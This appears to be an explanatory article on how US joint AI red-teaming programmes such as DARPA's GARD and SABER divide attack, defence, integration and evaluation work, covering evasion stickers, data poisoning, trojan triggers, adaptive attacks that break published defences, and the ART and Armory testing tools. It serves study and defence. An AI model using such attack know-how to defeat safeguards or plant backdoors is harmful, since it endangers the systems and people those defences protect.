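# How joint AI red-teaming programmes divide work between attack, defence and government evaluation teams

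## The teams in a joint AI red-teaming programme

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system, usually with its developer's cooperation, to find out how it fails. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "artificial intelligence red-teaming" as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A single team can do all of this work, but in a joint programme several organisations share it. Some make attacks, others build defences or common software, and a government body usually scores the results. Three US research programmes, GARD and TrojAI from 2019 and SABER from 2025, have each divided the work differently. Since 2023, governments have also tested AI companies' commercial models.

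*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the name to Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Cybersecurity specialists adopted the colours, and AI developers took them from cybersecurity. Many people now use "AI red teaming" to mean only typing prompts into a chatbot until it misbehaves. CSET points out that this leaves out every AI system that is not a language model, as well as attacks such as tampering with training data.

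The research programmes use "AI red team" in the wider sense. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened its SABER programme with a call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The call describes an AI red team as a group of experts who imitate an adversary and look for weaknesses in all the AI-related parts of a system.

### Five jobs and one road sign

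A cybersecurity exercise has attackers, defenders and a referee. In NIST's definitions, the referee, or *White Team*, helps set the rules and metrics, scores the teams and writes up the lessons. The defenders, or *blue team*, work against mock attackers under rules monitored by this neutral group. A joint AI programme also needs someone to supply the AI system and someone to make attacks by different authors run in the same software.

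An invented example shows all five. A road authority owns an image classifier, a program that gives each photo of a road sign one label, such as "stop" or "speed limit". The authority wants to know whether a vandal or a saboteur could make the classifier give the wrong label.

The road authority is the system owner, the team that supplies the AI system. It hands over the classifier, or a connection to it, along with the list of labels, the camera's specification and some sample photographs.

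An attack team develops ways to make the system fail, for use in testing. In this case it designs a pattern of stickers that leads the classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes a similar attack, in which researchers defeated a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers on real signs. The attack team passes on the pattern, the software that generated it and a note of the conditions in which it worked, such as daylight and a camera within 20 metres.

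A second attack team may have written its software for a different image format, and a third may deliver a glare-resistant printing material and no code at all. The integrator combines these separately built attacks into something other people can use. This may be a toolkit, which lets a tester choose and use attack tools through one framework, or a testbed, which is software that runs chosen attacks against chosen models and defences under fixed conditions. Integration can distort a result without anyone noticing. If the integrator prints the stickers too pale, the classifier may label the sign correctly and seem more robust than it is. DARPA therefore wants SABER's integrator to ensure that attacks lose as little effectiveness as possible when they move from the computer to the field, where viewing angle, weather and glare interfere.

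The defence team builds methods to prevent, detect or repair the effects of attacks. It receives the classifier, and perhaps the toolkit, and returns a changed classifier or an extra program that flags suspicious pictures. It might retrain the classifier on photographs of stickered signs with their correct labels. NIST counts this technique, adversarial training, among the few defences that have proved resilient, though it usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. Some programmes have no defence team. Team colours do not reliably identify roles. For example, SABER's "blue teams" are the system owners, as the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

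The last team is the government evaluator, a government body or a laboratory working for one, which designs the tests and scores the results. It receives the toolkit, the original classifier and the defended one, and chooses the signs, distances and weather for the tests. It may also run the defence team's software on photographs that the team never sees, which is called a sealed test.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as a failure, and that choice can change the score substantially. Suppose it photographs 200 stop signs and the original classifier labels 160 correctly. The evaluator excludes the other 40 because the classifier gets them wrong even without an attack. It then puts stickers on the 160 signs and photographs them again. The classifier now mislabels 120, including 60 as "speed limit", the label the attack team was aiming for. The attack success rate is the share of attempts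 in which an attack produces the intended failure. If any wrong label counts, the rate is 120 out of 160, or 75%. If only "speed limit" counts, it is 37.5%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell which rule the evaluator applied.

The road authority then learns from the results which signs are at risk, the attack team learns where its stickers stopped working, and the defence team, if there is one, learns which attacks got past its defences.

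### Three kinds of attack

The stickers are an example of what NIST calls evasion. The attacker leaves the classifier unchanged and alters its input, either by changing what the camera sees or by editing the digital image before it reaches the classifier. The change can be too small for a person to notice, or it can be visible but look harmless, like stickers on a sign.

An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning the training data. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so an attacker who can add or change some of them can change what it learns. In the road-sign case, the attacker might slip photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit" into the authority's collection. Crude poisoning makes the classifier worse at everything, so ordinary accuracy checks tend to catch it. Selective poisoning is harder to find. In DARPA's example, an attacker breaks into the data store used to retrain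 a vehicle's vision model and tampers with the data so that the model does badly in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges.

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger is present. A trojaned road-sign classifier might label every sign correctly except those with a small yellow square in one corner, which it labels "speed limit". An evaluator who tests it on ordinary photographs will find nothing wrong. Poisoning the training data is one way to plant a trojan. The attacker adds the yellow square to some training photographs and changes their labels. An attacker who controls the model can also plant one directly.

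Attackers can target real systems at many points. Bastian marked eight on a diagram of an AI-enabled military system, including the surroundings that the sensors record, the sensors themselves, the database of training examples and the finished model.

The kind of attack also determines what the teams exchange and when. The attack team can supply adversarial stickers after the classifier is finished. To test poisoning, it must supply the tampered data before training, and the system owner or the evaluator must agree to train a classifier on that data. The natural test for trojans is a detection exercise, in which the attack team hands over finished models and the defence team has to identify which ones are trojaned without knowing the trigger.

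### Four access levels

The access level describes how much an attacker knows about the system. An attack team that has a full copy of the classifier has a much easier task than one that has only seen the authority's cars drive past.

| Access level | What the attacker knows | In the road-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | All of the system | The team has the classifier, its internal settings and the training photographs |
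| Gray-box | Part of it | The team knows the classifier's design but not its settings, or has the classifier but not the training photographs |
| Black-box | Only its answers | The team can submit pictures and read the labels that come back |
| Hidden-box | Almost nothing | The team knows that the cars carry a sign classifier and cannot submit pictures to it |

The first three names are standard, although NIST extends "black-box" to attackers with no knowledge at all. The fourth is less settled. When a prospective bidder asked whether SABER would include "no box" tests, DARPA replied in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would experiment with "hidden-box" access, but did not define the term. Two related terms suggest what it meant. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*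 (2022) defines a no-box attacker as one with no access to the model's training data or outputs, and only a few examples that the model probably handles correctly. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the call for the GARD programme, includes a category of "blind" attacks, in which the attacker knows little and cannot query the system.

Even then, the attack team can train its own substitute classifier, design stickers that fool it, and hope that they fool the real one too. They often do, because different models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

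The testers' level of access affects what a test can show. White-box access lets them learn how much damage the best-informed attacker could do. Real attackers seldom have that much access, and DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) warns that laboratory demonstrations with full access do not necessarily show how well an attack would work in a military operation. A hidden-box test comes closer to real conditions, but a failed hidden-box attack is weak evidence of safety, since the next attacker may know more.

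An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as well as knowledge of the model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. If the defence team adds a filter that looks for black and white stickers, an adaptive attacker studies the filter and works around it. NIST describes many published defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including 13 that one group of researchers defeated with adaptive attacks. Ready-made attacks alone are therefore a fairly easy test of a defence.

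### How a US research programme hires its teams

DARPA pays outside organisations to do most of its research. A programme begins with a published call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement, which sets out the goal, schedule, measures of success and separate pieces of work on offer. Each bidder applies to do a particular piece of work, which GARD's call labels a "technical area" and SABER's labels a "technical team".

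For SABER, bidders could first send in a short abstract, and DARPA promised a written reply encouraging or discouraging a full proposal. Full proposals were due eight weeks after the call appeared. The agency judges proposals on technical merit first, then on their contribution to its mission, then on whether the costs and schedule are realistic. The winners are companies and universities, which often bring in subcontractors. Official documents call each winner, or contracted team, a "performer". DARPA planned several awards for inventing defences in GARD and several for inventing attacks in SABER, with a single award in each programme for the common software.

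In both programmes, DARPA described the government evaluator's role to bidders but did not invite bids for it. For SABER's government team, DARPA named as possible members University Affiliated Research Centers, Federally Funded Research and Development Centers, national laboratories and government experts. The centres in the first two groups are not government departments, but they do long-term research for the government and depend largely on its money. Such an evaluator has no product in the contest, so it is independent of the contracted teams. It is much less independent of the sponsor, because it works for the agency that pays for the programme.

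A programme's call for proposals can separate jobs or combine them. DARPA's rules for GARD barred an organisation that won defence work from also building the evaluation software, whereas SABER puts the attack teams, the integrator and the government team into one red team.

### Who makes the attacks, who sees them and who scores

These three questions apply to every programme, and the answers can greatly change the measured attack success rate. In the road-sign example, the same defended classifier could be tested on the 160 stop signs under three conditions (these figures are also invented). If the defence team had the stickers while it worked, the evaluator might record 16 failures, an attack success rate of 10%. If the stickers came from an attack team whose work the defenders had never seen, the evaluator might record 64 failures (40%). If that attack team had also studied the defence,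 the count might reach 112 (70%).

The variety and strength of the attacks depend on who makes them. A defence team that writes its own attacks will tend to write ones it knows how to stop, while an evaluator that writes them all can control the test closely but limits it to what its own staff thought of. Defenders may study the attacks in advance and attackers may study the defence, so both kinds of access have to be traced. The scorer chooses the test conditions, such as the signs and the weather, and defines failure. A scorer who also made the attacks, or who belongs to the red team, has a stake in the results.

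## GARD, 2019: defence teams judged by an independent evaluator

Before GARD, researchers who invented a defence usually also chose the attacks, ran them and reported the score. Between 2018 and 2020, outsiders retested some of the most prominent defences with their own attacks and broke most of them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, that were meant to withstand white-box attackers. Seven depended on an effect that the researchers named obfuscated gradients. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier usually calculates how small changes in each pixel affect its output, then uses the result to decide which pixels to alter. Some defences disrupt this calculation but leave the classifier as easy to fool as before, so they look strong because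 standard attacks fail. Athalye and colleagues found ways around the disruption and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their classifiers were right less than half the time under attack.

The teams that built the defences had not necessarily misreported their results. One team recoded the brightness of each pixel before the classifier processed it, added adversarial training, and measured 80% accuracy under an attack it had designed to test the combination. Athalye and colleagues also got 80% with that attack, but their own attack reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the recoding had weakened the defence. Another team dismissed a stronger test of its defence as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to run it, and accuracy fell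 from 32.8% to zero.

Their main advice was to test each defence with adaptive attacks, built only after the defence is final. Researchers took this advice, and the share of new defences whose authors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Many of the original authors had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. All the author teams agreed that the new attacks worked, except one that did not reply. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found much the same with language models. They bypassed 12 defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although the original papers had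 reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

Part of the difficulty, as Athalye and colleagues point out, is that an attacker needs to find only one way through a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. Defenders who test their own defence and find no way through may not have looked hard enough.

### The teams and their jobs

DARPA announced GARD in February 2019, between the two studies. The agency said in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that existing defences targeted specific attacks and remained vulnerable to others. It wanted defences against the many possible attacks in a given situation, tested by someone other than their inventors.

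DARPA's call for proposals created three kinds of contracted team. The theory teams (TA1.1) were to work out why models are vulnerable, how to measure that vulnerability, and what limits apply to any defence. The defence teams (TA1.2) were to build working defences. Each had to protect systems that process still images as well as systems that process sound, video or both. They could defend against tampered training data, tampered inputs or both. A single integrator (TA2) was to build the testbed, which became the Armory software. A government evaluator, separate from all three, ran the evaluations.

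| Task | Who did it, according to the call |
|---|---|
| Design the test scenarios | The government evaluator, with suggestions from the integrator and the other contracted teams |
| Choose the published attacks | The government, at the start and again before evaluations |
| Turn those attacks into working software | The integrator |
| Supply the ordinary defences used for comparison | The integrator |
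| Build new defences | The defence teams |
| Run the main evaluations | The government evaluator, on the integrator's testbed |

A scenario sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change, along with the limits on the defence. *Scenarios*, the documentation for the Armory testbed, describes one from 2020 in which a program sorts overhead photographs into 45 types of scene. A human operator pays partial attention at most, so the attacker may alter the photographs only in ways that a quick glance would miss. For the black-box part of the test, the testers planned to prepare their attacks on a substitute model or dataset that they withheld from the defence teams.

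The programme was to last 48 months, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, and DARPA told bidders to assume a start on 1 December 2019. The main evaluations were to come near the end of each phase, with less formal ones in between. The tests were to grow harder, moving from single sensors in phase 1 to several cameras or microphones in phase 2 and combinations of different kinds of sensor, such as video with sound, in phase 3. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world, and the rest could be digital or simulated.

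DARPA promised the defence teams "ample notice" of the scenarios but did not specify how many days. The attacks came from the open literature, so a diligent team could study most of them in advance. Notice is useful because a defence written for colour photographs may not run on infrared ones, but notice also makes the test easier than a surprise attack would be.

About two years into the programme, its manager, Bruce Draper, told Federal News Network that 13 contracted teams were at work. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of them, with Intel as prime contractor, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*. In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said that universities had developed most of the defensive algorithms, while companies such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six had done most of the work on testing.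 DARPA (2021) credits MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, with the testbed's datasets and scenarios. The call assigned scenario design to the government evaluator, so MITRE probably filled at least part of that role.

### Why a defence team could not build the testbed

An organisation could bid for both TA1 and TA2, in separate proposals. If DARPA chose it for any TA1 work, whether theory or defence, it could not hold any part of TA2. DARPA said this was to avoid a conflict of interest between research and evaluation and to keep the test results objective.

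The integrator could affect scores in several ways without doing the scoring. It wrote the software for the attacks, and a poorly implemented attack makes every defence look better. It also wrote the ordinary defences that the evaluator compared with the new ones, and weak versions of those make any new defence look like a bigger advance. A company with its own defence in the contest would have had a reason to do both jobs badly. Even an honest company might have tested its attacks mainly on its own defence and stopped improving them once that defence withstood them.

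The separation was incomplete. One organisation could do both theory and defence work, and the theory teams were to recommend conditions for the scenarios and supply measures that the integrator had to include in the testbed. All the contracted teams could help discuss which scenarios and attacks to use. A defence team could therefore influence the test, although it could not build or run it.

The evaluator also depended on the integrator's work. The evaluator could add to the testbed, but the call did not require it to write a second version of each attack as a check. The conflict-of-interest rule did not protect against an honest mistake by the integrator.

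### Only published attacks

The call's most debatable rule was that GARD would rely "exclusively on published attacks", including any that appeared during its four years. Inventing new attacks to advance a team's research was out of scope. If there were too few published attacks for a team's research, the government would negotiate changes to that team's contract. This was a real possibility for audio research because, according to DARPA, the literature in 2019 contained no physical attacks on audio systems.

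DARPA stated the rule without defending it, but there is a reasonable case for it. If every team faces the same known attacks, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the defences. Outsiders can also look up the attacks and repeat the tests. Draper wanted that kind of openness, and in DARPA's 2021 announcement of the public tools he compared it to cryptography, where people trust a system because it has survived public attempts to break it. The rule also kept a dozen teams' money and effort on defence rather than on inventing new attacks. GARD's teams were meant to be able to publish their research freely, and a stock of new attacks might have made that harder.

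The objection follows from the definition of an adaptive attack, which is one designed for a specific defence. A published attack usually predates the defence it is used to test, so the rule, taken literally, excludes the kind of attack that had broken so many defences in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar mistake in 2020 in papers that reused attacks designed for someone else's defence. DARPA itself said in 2021 that researchers often expect a defence to work across a range of attacks, then discover that a minor variation defeats it.

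The call partly addresses this by requiring the integrator to adapt published attacks "as necessary to the Evaluation Scenarios", for example so that they would work in the physical world or with black-box access. In the road-sign example, the integrator could rework a published sticker pattern to survive glare and distance. But these changes take no account of the defence, so a glare-proof black and white sticker will still set off a filter that looks for black and white stickers.

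How much the rule mattered depends on what counts as a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to defeat the 13 defences they tested, only well-known tools tailored to each one. If GARD's testers could do the same and still call the result a published attack, the rule would have mattered little. They apparently meant to tailor their attacks, as adaptive attacks "will be performed on defenses" according to the scenario documents in Armory from June 2020 onwards. But these documents describe a plan and do not show how much effort went into attacking each defence.

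This sort of attack takes considerable effort. No single strategy worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning. GARD had no attack team to do this work. The integrator had one contract and a large piece of software to build and maintain, and the evaluator had to design scenarios for images, sound and video. The defence teams could attack their own work with known methods, and Google Research gave them a set of deliberately flawed defences to practise on. This was useful, but it left part of the search for weaknesses to the people who had built the defences.

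DARPA gave the theory teams the problem of attacks that nobody had thought of yet. Draper told Federal News Network that the defences were meant to stop known attacks, while the theory was meant to cover "the unknown attack". If the theorists could prove that a defence holds against every attack of some kind, it would not matter that the testers had tried only published ones. By 2023 such proofs were still a distant prospect. Draper said in the Open Source Initiative podcast that practice was ahead of theory. Key length gives some idea of how secure encryption is, but AI defence had no equivalent measure.

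### The two scores

DARPA built its scores from four measurements of accuracy, meaning the share of answers that the system gets right:

- N is the accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is the accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is the accuracy under attack with a baseline defence, an existing method used for comparison.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

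DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

A score of 0 means that the defence made no difference, and 1 means that it restored everything the attack had taken away. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defence with the existing one:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Any score above 1 means that the new defence recovered more than the baseline did.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time (N = 90) and an attack cuts this to 10% (P = 10). With the baseline defence it is right 40% of the time (B = 40), and with the new defence 60% (M = 60). The attack took away 80 points and the new defence recovered 50 of them, so DFOM is 50/80, or 0.625. The baseline recovered 30, so DIBD is 50/30, or about 1.67.

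The call set targets that rose with each phase. Each pair below lists the DFOM to exceed, followed by the DIBD.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |
| Video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The example defence meets both phase 1 targets for images but neither of the phase 2 targets. With the same attack and baseline, it would need an accuracy above 70% to pass phase 2.

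In this example, a defence could pass phase 3 only by making the classifier more accurate under attack than it had been without one. A perfect defence, with M at 90, would have a DIBD of 80/30, or about 2.67, which is below the target of 3. In general, DIBD can reach 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and a score of 100 for sound and video requires a baseline that recovers less than a hundredth. The last targets were therefore based on the assumption that existing defences for sound and video were close to useless. That may have been fair in 2019, but it made the target depend on how bad the baseline was.

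Scores also vary with the sample of pictures, so DARPA asked for the whole spread of results and wanted the targets to fall "in the 90th percentile" of it. Read literally, this would let a defence pass if only the best tenth of its results reached the target. DARPA may have meant that nine-tenths of the results should reach it.

### A weak attack can flatter a defence

The call also lists a simpler quantity, N − M, the accuracy still missing once the defence is in place. In the example this is 30 points, and smaller is better. DARPA warned that someone could game this measure by pairing a weak attack with a weak defence. Suppose the attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 85%, and the defence raises it to 86%. N − M is then 4 points, which looks far better than 30, but the defence has recovered only one of the five lost points. Its DFOM is therefore 0.2, below the phase 1 target.

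DFOM corrects for an attack that is weak in general, but not for one that is poorly suited to a particular defence, because it takes the attack's strength from P, which the evaluator measures on the undefended system. In the original example, the published attack brings the undefended classifier down to 10%, and the new defence holds accuracy at 60%. If an adaptive attack on the same defence brought accuracy down to 20%, DFOM would drop from 0.625 to 0.125, with N and P unchanged. The evaluator could not have known this from the first set of figures and would have needed a better attack to find it.

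The published baseline figures show how this could happen. For the overhead photographs, Armory lists 93% accuracy with no attack, 6% under one kind of attack, and 40% under that attack with the baseline defence. The call had suggested adversarial training as a baseline, but this scenario used JPEG compression, the ordinary method for making image files smaller. It recovers 34 of the 87 lost percentage points, a DFOM of 0.39, which is above the phase 1 target. But the testers had prepared the altered photographs using the undefended classifier, so the attack did not account for the compression. An adaptive attack might have reduced accuracy to much less than 40%.

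This makes DIBD hard to interpret too. If the testers used adaptive attacks on the new defences but kept 40% as the baseline, the new defences would face a harder test than the old one did. A fair comparison would need adaptive attacks on both.

In some scenarios DIBD breaks down altogether:

- With a different attack on the overhead photographs, which covers part of the picture with a patch, accuracy is 23% with no defence and 21% with the baseline. B − P is then −2. A new defence that reached 30% would score −3.5 and one that reached 60% would score −18.5, so the better defence gets the lower score.
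- In a test that combines radar and optical satellite images, accuracy under attack is zero with or without the baseline. DIBD would require dividing by zero.
- In one of the video tests, the attack reduces accuracy from 92% to zero and simple video compression brings it back to 81%. Even a perfect defence would have a DIBD of about 1.14, below the phase 1 target of 1.3.

The last case uses the mildest setting of one attack, and compression did much worse at stronger settings. The evaluator could presumably have excluded such cases or used DFOM alone, but a single average of DIBD across scenarios would mean very little.

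Neither DFOM nor DIBD counts how much a defence reduces performance when there is no attack. In a test of object detection in satellite images, Armory lists an average precision before any attack of 0.284 without compression as a defence and 0.232 with it. Average precision measures how well a program finds and labels objects. DARPA planned to look at other measures alongside the two ratios, including false alarms, computing time and energy use, and said that a defence might meet its target and still be too expensive to use.

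### What DARPA reported at the end

In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both digital noise and physical attacks such as stickers. DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads AI technology across the military, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

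Turek gave no scores, and DARPA does not appear to have published final DFOM or DIBD results for the defence teams. DARPA's web page *GARD* describes the programme's aims and the tools it released. The baseline figures give N, P and B for several scenarios, but calculating a score also requires M, the accuracy with a GARD team's defence in place. Without the evaluator's results, an outsider cannot tell whether any team recovered 95% of the lost accuracy, or whether DARPA kept that target to the end. The defence teams' contracts called for publications, but a team's paper about its own defence, though it can be useful, is not the independent score that the programme was set up to produce.

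Draper's expectations were more modest than the phase 3 targets. In the Open Source Initiative podcast, recorded about a year before the funding was due to end, Draper compared the contest to a game of cat and mouse and did not expect anyone to find a defence that would work forever. By then, the practical aim was to give developers the best known defences and a way to replace them quickly when someone broke them.

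## GARD's shared attack library and testbed, 2019 to 2026

In December 2021, while GARD was still running, DARPA released the software and data behind its tests. The release had four main parts.

| Part | Maker | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM | A library of attacks and defences that share one interface |
| Armory | Two Six Technologies | The testbed, which runs a chosen attack against a chosen model and defence |
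| APRICOT | MITRE | Photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors |
| Self-study repository | Google Research | Deliberately flawed defences for testers to practise on |

### One interface for many attacks

Researchers usually publish an attack as code for their own model, written in whichever machine-learning framework they prefer. Anyone who wants to try it on a different model may have to rewrite part of it. To run 10 attacks against 10 models, a tester could need 100 adaptations. A common interface reduces that to 20, one for each attack and one for each model.

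ART provides that interface. IBM started the library before GARD, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works. ART's central component is a wrapper, a layer of code around each model that makes them all respond to the same commands. The basic wrapper's commands get the model's answers, train it, count its possible labels and save it. An attack written for ART uses these commands, so it can run on models from different frameworks without changes.

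The type of wrapper determines which attacks a tester can run. A black-box attack uses only the model's answers, so the tester can wrap any Python function that returns them. Many white-box attacks also need gradients, which measure how small changes in each pixel affect the output, so they run only on models whose wrapper can calculate gradients. The tester can also give the wrapper a list of defences, which it applies in order.

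The library grows when outside contributors adapt published attacks to ART's interface and submit the code, which a maintainer merges into the next release. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0*, that version added two evasion attacks and a method for detecting altered inputs. An undated Linux Foundation page lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules.

ART 1.0.0 included thermometer encoding, a pixel-recoding defence that Athalye and colleagues had already broken, so a method's inclusion in the library does not mean that it works. Including broken defences helps testers compare old defences with new ones, but a developer looking for protection could easily choose one that fails.

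GARD's call assigned one integrator to turn published attacks into working software, but much of that work took place in IBM's library, ART. The acknowledgements for ART and for Two Six's testbed, Armory, list different DARPA contracts, so DARPA apparently paid for them separately. Armory took most of its attacks from ART, so its results depended on IBM's code as well as Two Six's. That code was public, so people outside GARD could check it for mistakes.

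### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose that a tester wants to know whether a defence protects the road authority's sign classifier. With ART and Armory, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. The tester puts an ART wrapper around the classifier and enters some basic facts about it, such as the size of the pictures and the range of pixel values.
2. The tester chooses a scenario and an attack from ART that fits it. If the attacker can only put stickers on signs, the tester picks an attack that alters one patch of the picture.
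3. The tester writes the choices into a configuration file, which identifies the model, the photographs, the attack and its settings, such as the size of the patch.
4. The tester adds a defence to the file. It can act on the picture before the classifier processes it, as JPEG compression does, or correct the classifier's output afterwards.
5. Armory starts a container, a self-contained software package that runs the same way on different computers, and carries out the test. The newer version of Armory measures the classifier on ordinary photographs, then under attack, then under attack with the defence in place.
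6. The tester compares the three results. They correspond to N, P and M in GARD's formulas, so they are enough to calculate a DFOM score.

The tester can try another defence by changing that part of the file and running the test again. Attacks and defences are interchangeable because Armory's developers built both on ART's versions. Anyone with the same file, model and data can repeat the test, which was rarely easy when each research group wrote its own attack code.

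Repeatable tests also require the software to stay the same. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, a record of the newer version of Armory, lists one exact version of ART, 1.15.1, among its requirements. Fixing the version prevents ART updates from changing the scores, but it also leaves out attacks that contributors add later.

### What the tester still has to decide

Two testers can follow all six steps correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same defence, because each must choose how strong an attack to use. ART includes the fast gradient method, which alters a picture in a single step, and projected gradient descent, which makes many small changes and checks the effect after each one. A defence that stops the first may fail against the second. *CTI4AI* (2022), a paper by researchers outside GARD, used ART's fast gradient method to look for weaknesses in a model and share the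 findings. A simple attack is adequate for that purpose, since a single success reveals a weakness. If the attack fails, however, the tester learns little about whether the model is safe.

Some classifiers represent the brightness of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and others use 0 to 1. A common limit lets an attack change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. If a tester enters 0.03 for a classifier that uses the 0-to-255 scale, the attack can barely change the image. The test will run without an error message, and the classifier will appear robust.

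Adapting the attack to the defence is harder. The tester can prepare altered pictures on the undefended classifier and reuse them on the defended one, or include the defence in the wrapper and generate new pictures against the combination. The second test is usually tougher, but it can still mislead if the defence disrupts the gradient calculation. Defences that change each picture at random are also a problem, because an attack may succeed against one change and fail against the next. ART has a wrapper that averages over many random changes, but the tester has to recognise that the defence needs it.

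In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviewed nine sources on this kind of testing and found that these problems persist. In one of the sources, from 2020, researchers retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. ART now includes AutoAttack, so testers can run it without writing new code. AutoAttack is a good minimum test, but it uses the same four attacks against every defence, so it does not replace an adaptive attack.

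The tester also decides how to combine results from several attacks. If a classifier keeps 70% accuracy under two attacks and 10% under a third, its average is 50%, but a real attacker would use the third. An attacker who can choose the best attack for each picture may do better still. A 2023 benchmark in Talluri's review tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. In Talluri's own tests of leading image classifiers, average accuracy was 23.5 percentage points higher than worst-case accuracy.

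Software can make some of these decisions. Talluri built a tool that looks for signs of disrupted gradients before running attacks that need a lot of computation, and reports that it was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. In a 2025 study that Talluri cites, a language-model agent broke 75% of defences in exercise-style tasks but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap suggests that success on exercises is a poor predictor of success against real defences.

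### Printed patches and practice defences

APRICOT and the self-study repository dealt with two things that a common interface could not supply, physical evidence and skill.

Most ART attacks alter digital files, but for the dataset introduced in *APRICOT* (2019), researchers printed patches and photographed them in public places from various distances and angles and in different light. They designed each patch to make one of three object detectors (programs that find and label things in a picture) report an object that was not there. This proved difficult in uncontrolled surroundings, but it sometimes worked, even on detectors other than the one used to design the patch.

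The collection has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, according to *Segment and Complete* (2021), a paper about a defence that finds and removes patches. Defenders can develop their methods on 138 photographs of six patches and test them on 873 photographs of the other 54. The original data marked each patch only with a rectangle, so the researchers behind the defence had three people trace the exact outlines, then published the tracings.

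With APRICOT, testers can evaluate every defence on the same photographs without printing any patches. But the patches predate the defences, so they cannot be adapted to a particular defence. The test photographs are also public, so defenders could tune their method, deliberately or not, until it worked on those 54 patches.

Google's self-study repository was meant to make researchers better at testing defences. DARPA called its contents "test dummies", each based on a common idea for a defence. A researcher who works out why one fails should be quicker to spot the same fault in a real defence, including their own.

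### The case for and against open release

Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, argued for release by comparing AI security with cryptography, which improved by letting outsiders try to break its systems. He also argued that people trust a system when they know a skilled evaluator has tested it with the right tools and data, and GARD was offering a starting point for the skills, tools and data. The intended users included companies and civilian agencies as well as the armed forces. Draper wanted to spread the knowledge developers need to protect their own systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

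The comparison with cryptography is only partly convincing. Cryptographers can publish an encryption method because its security depends on a secret key that the user can replace, but most AI defences have no equivalent. Once a defence is public, an attacker can study it and design an adaptive attack, and its owner may have no quick way to change it. Open testing is still valuable because it exposes bad defences, many of which passed their inventors' own tests before GARD. But a defence that has survived a few years of public attacks is backed by much less evidence than an established encryption method.

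The tools could also help attackers, but Nicolae and colleagues argue that defenders need up-to-date attacks to test their defences. Another argument is that GARD relied on published attacks, so the release disclosed little that was secret.

That reply is good but incomplete, because maintained code with tutorials is easier to use than a description in a research paper, and ART saves an attacker the same work that it saves a tester. The benefit to defenders is also less certain, since it depends on developers running the tests and fixing what they find. The danger is limited because ART's white-box attacks need a copy of the model, or a good substitute for it, and a physical attack still has to work outdoors. For GARD, the case for release seems stronger than the case against. The case for release would be weaker for a programme that invented new attacks or aimed them at particular military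 systems, and DARPA restricts access to SABER's toolkit.

### HEART and the Pentagon's testers
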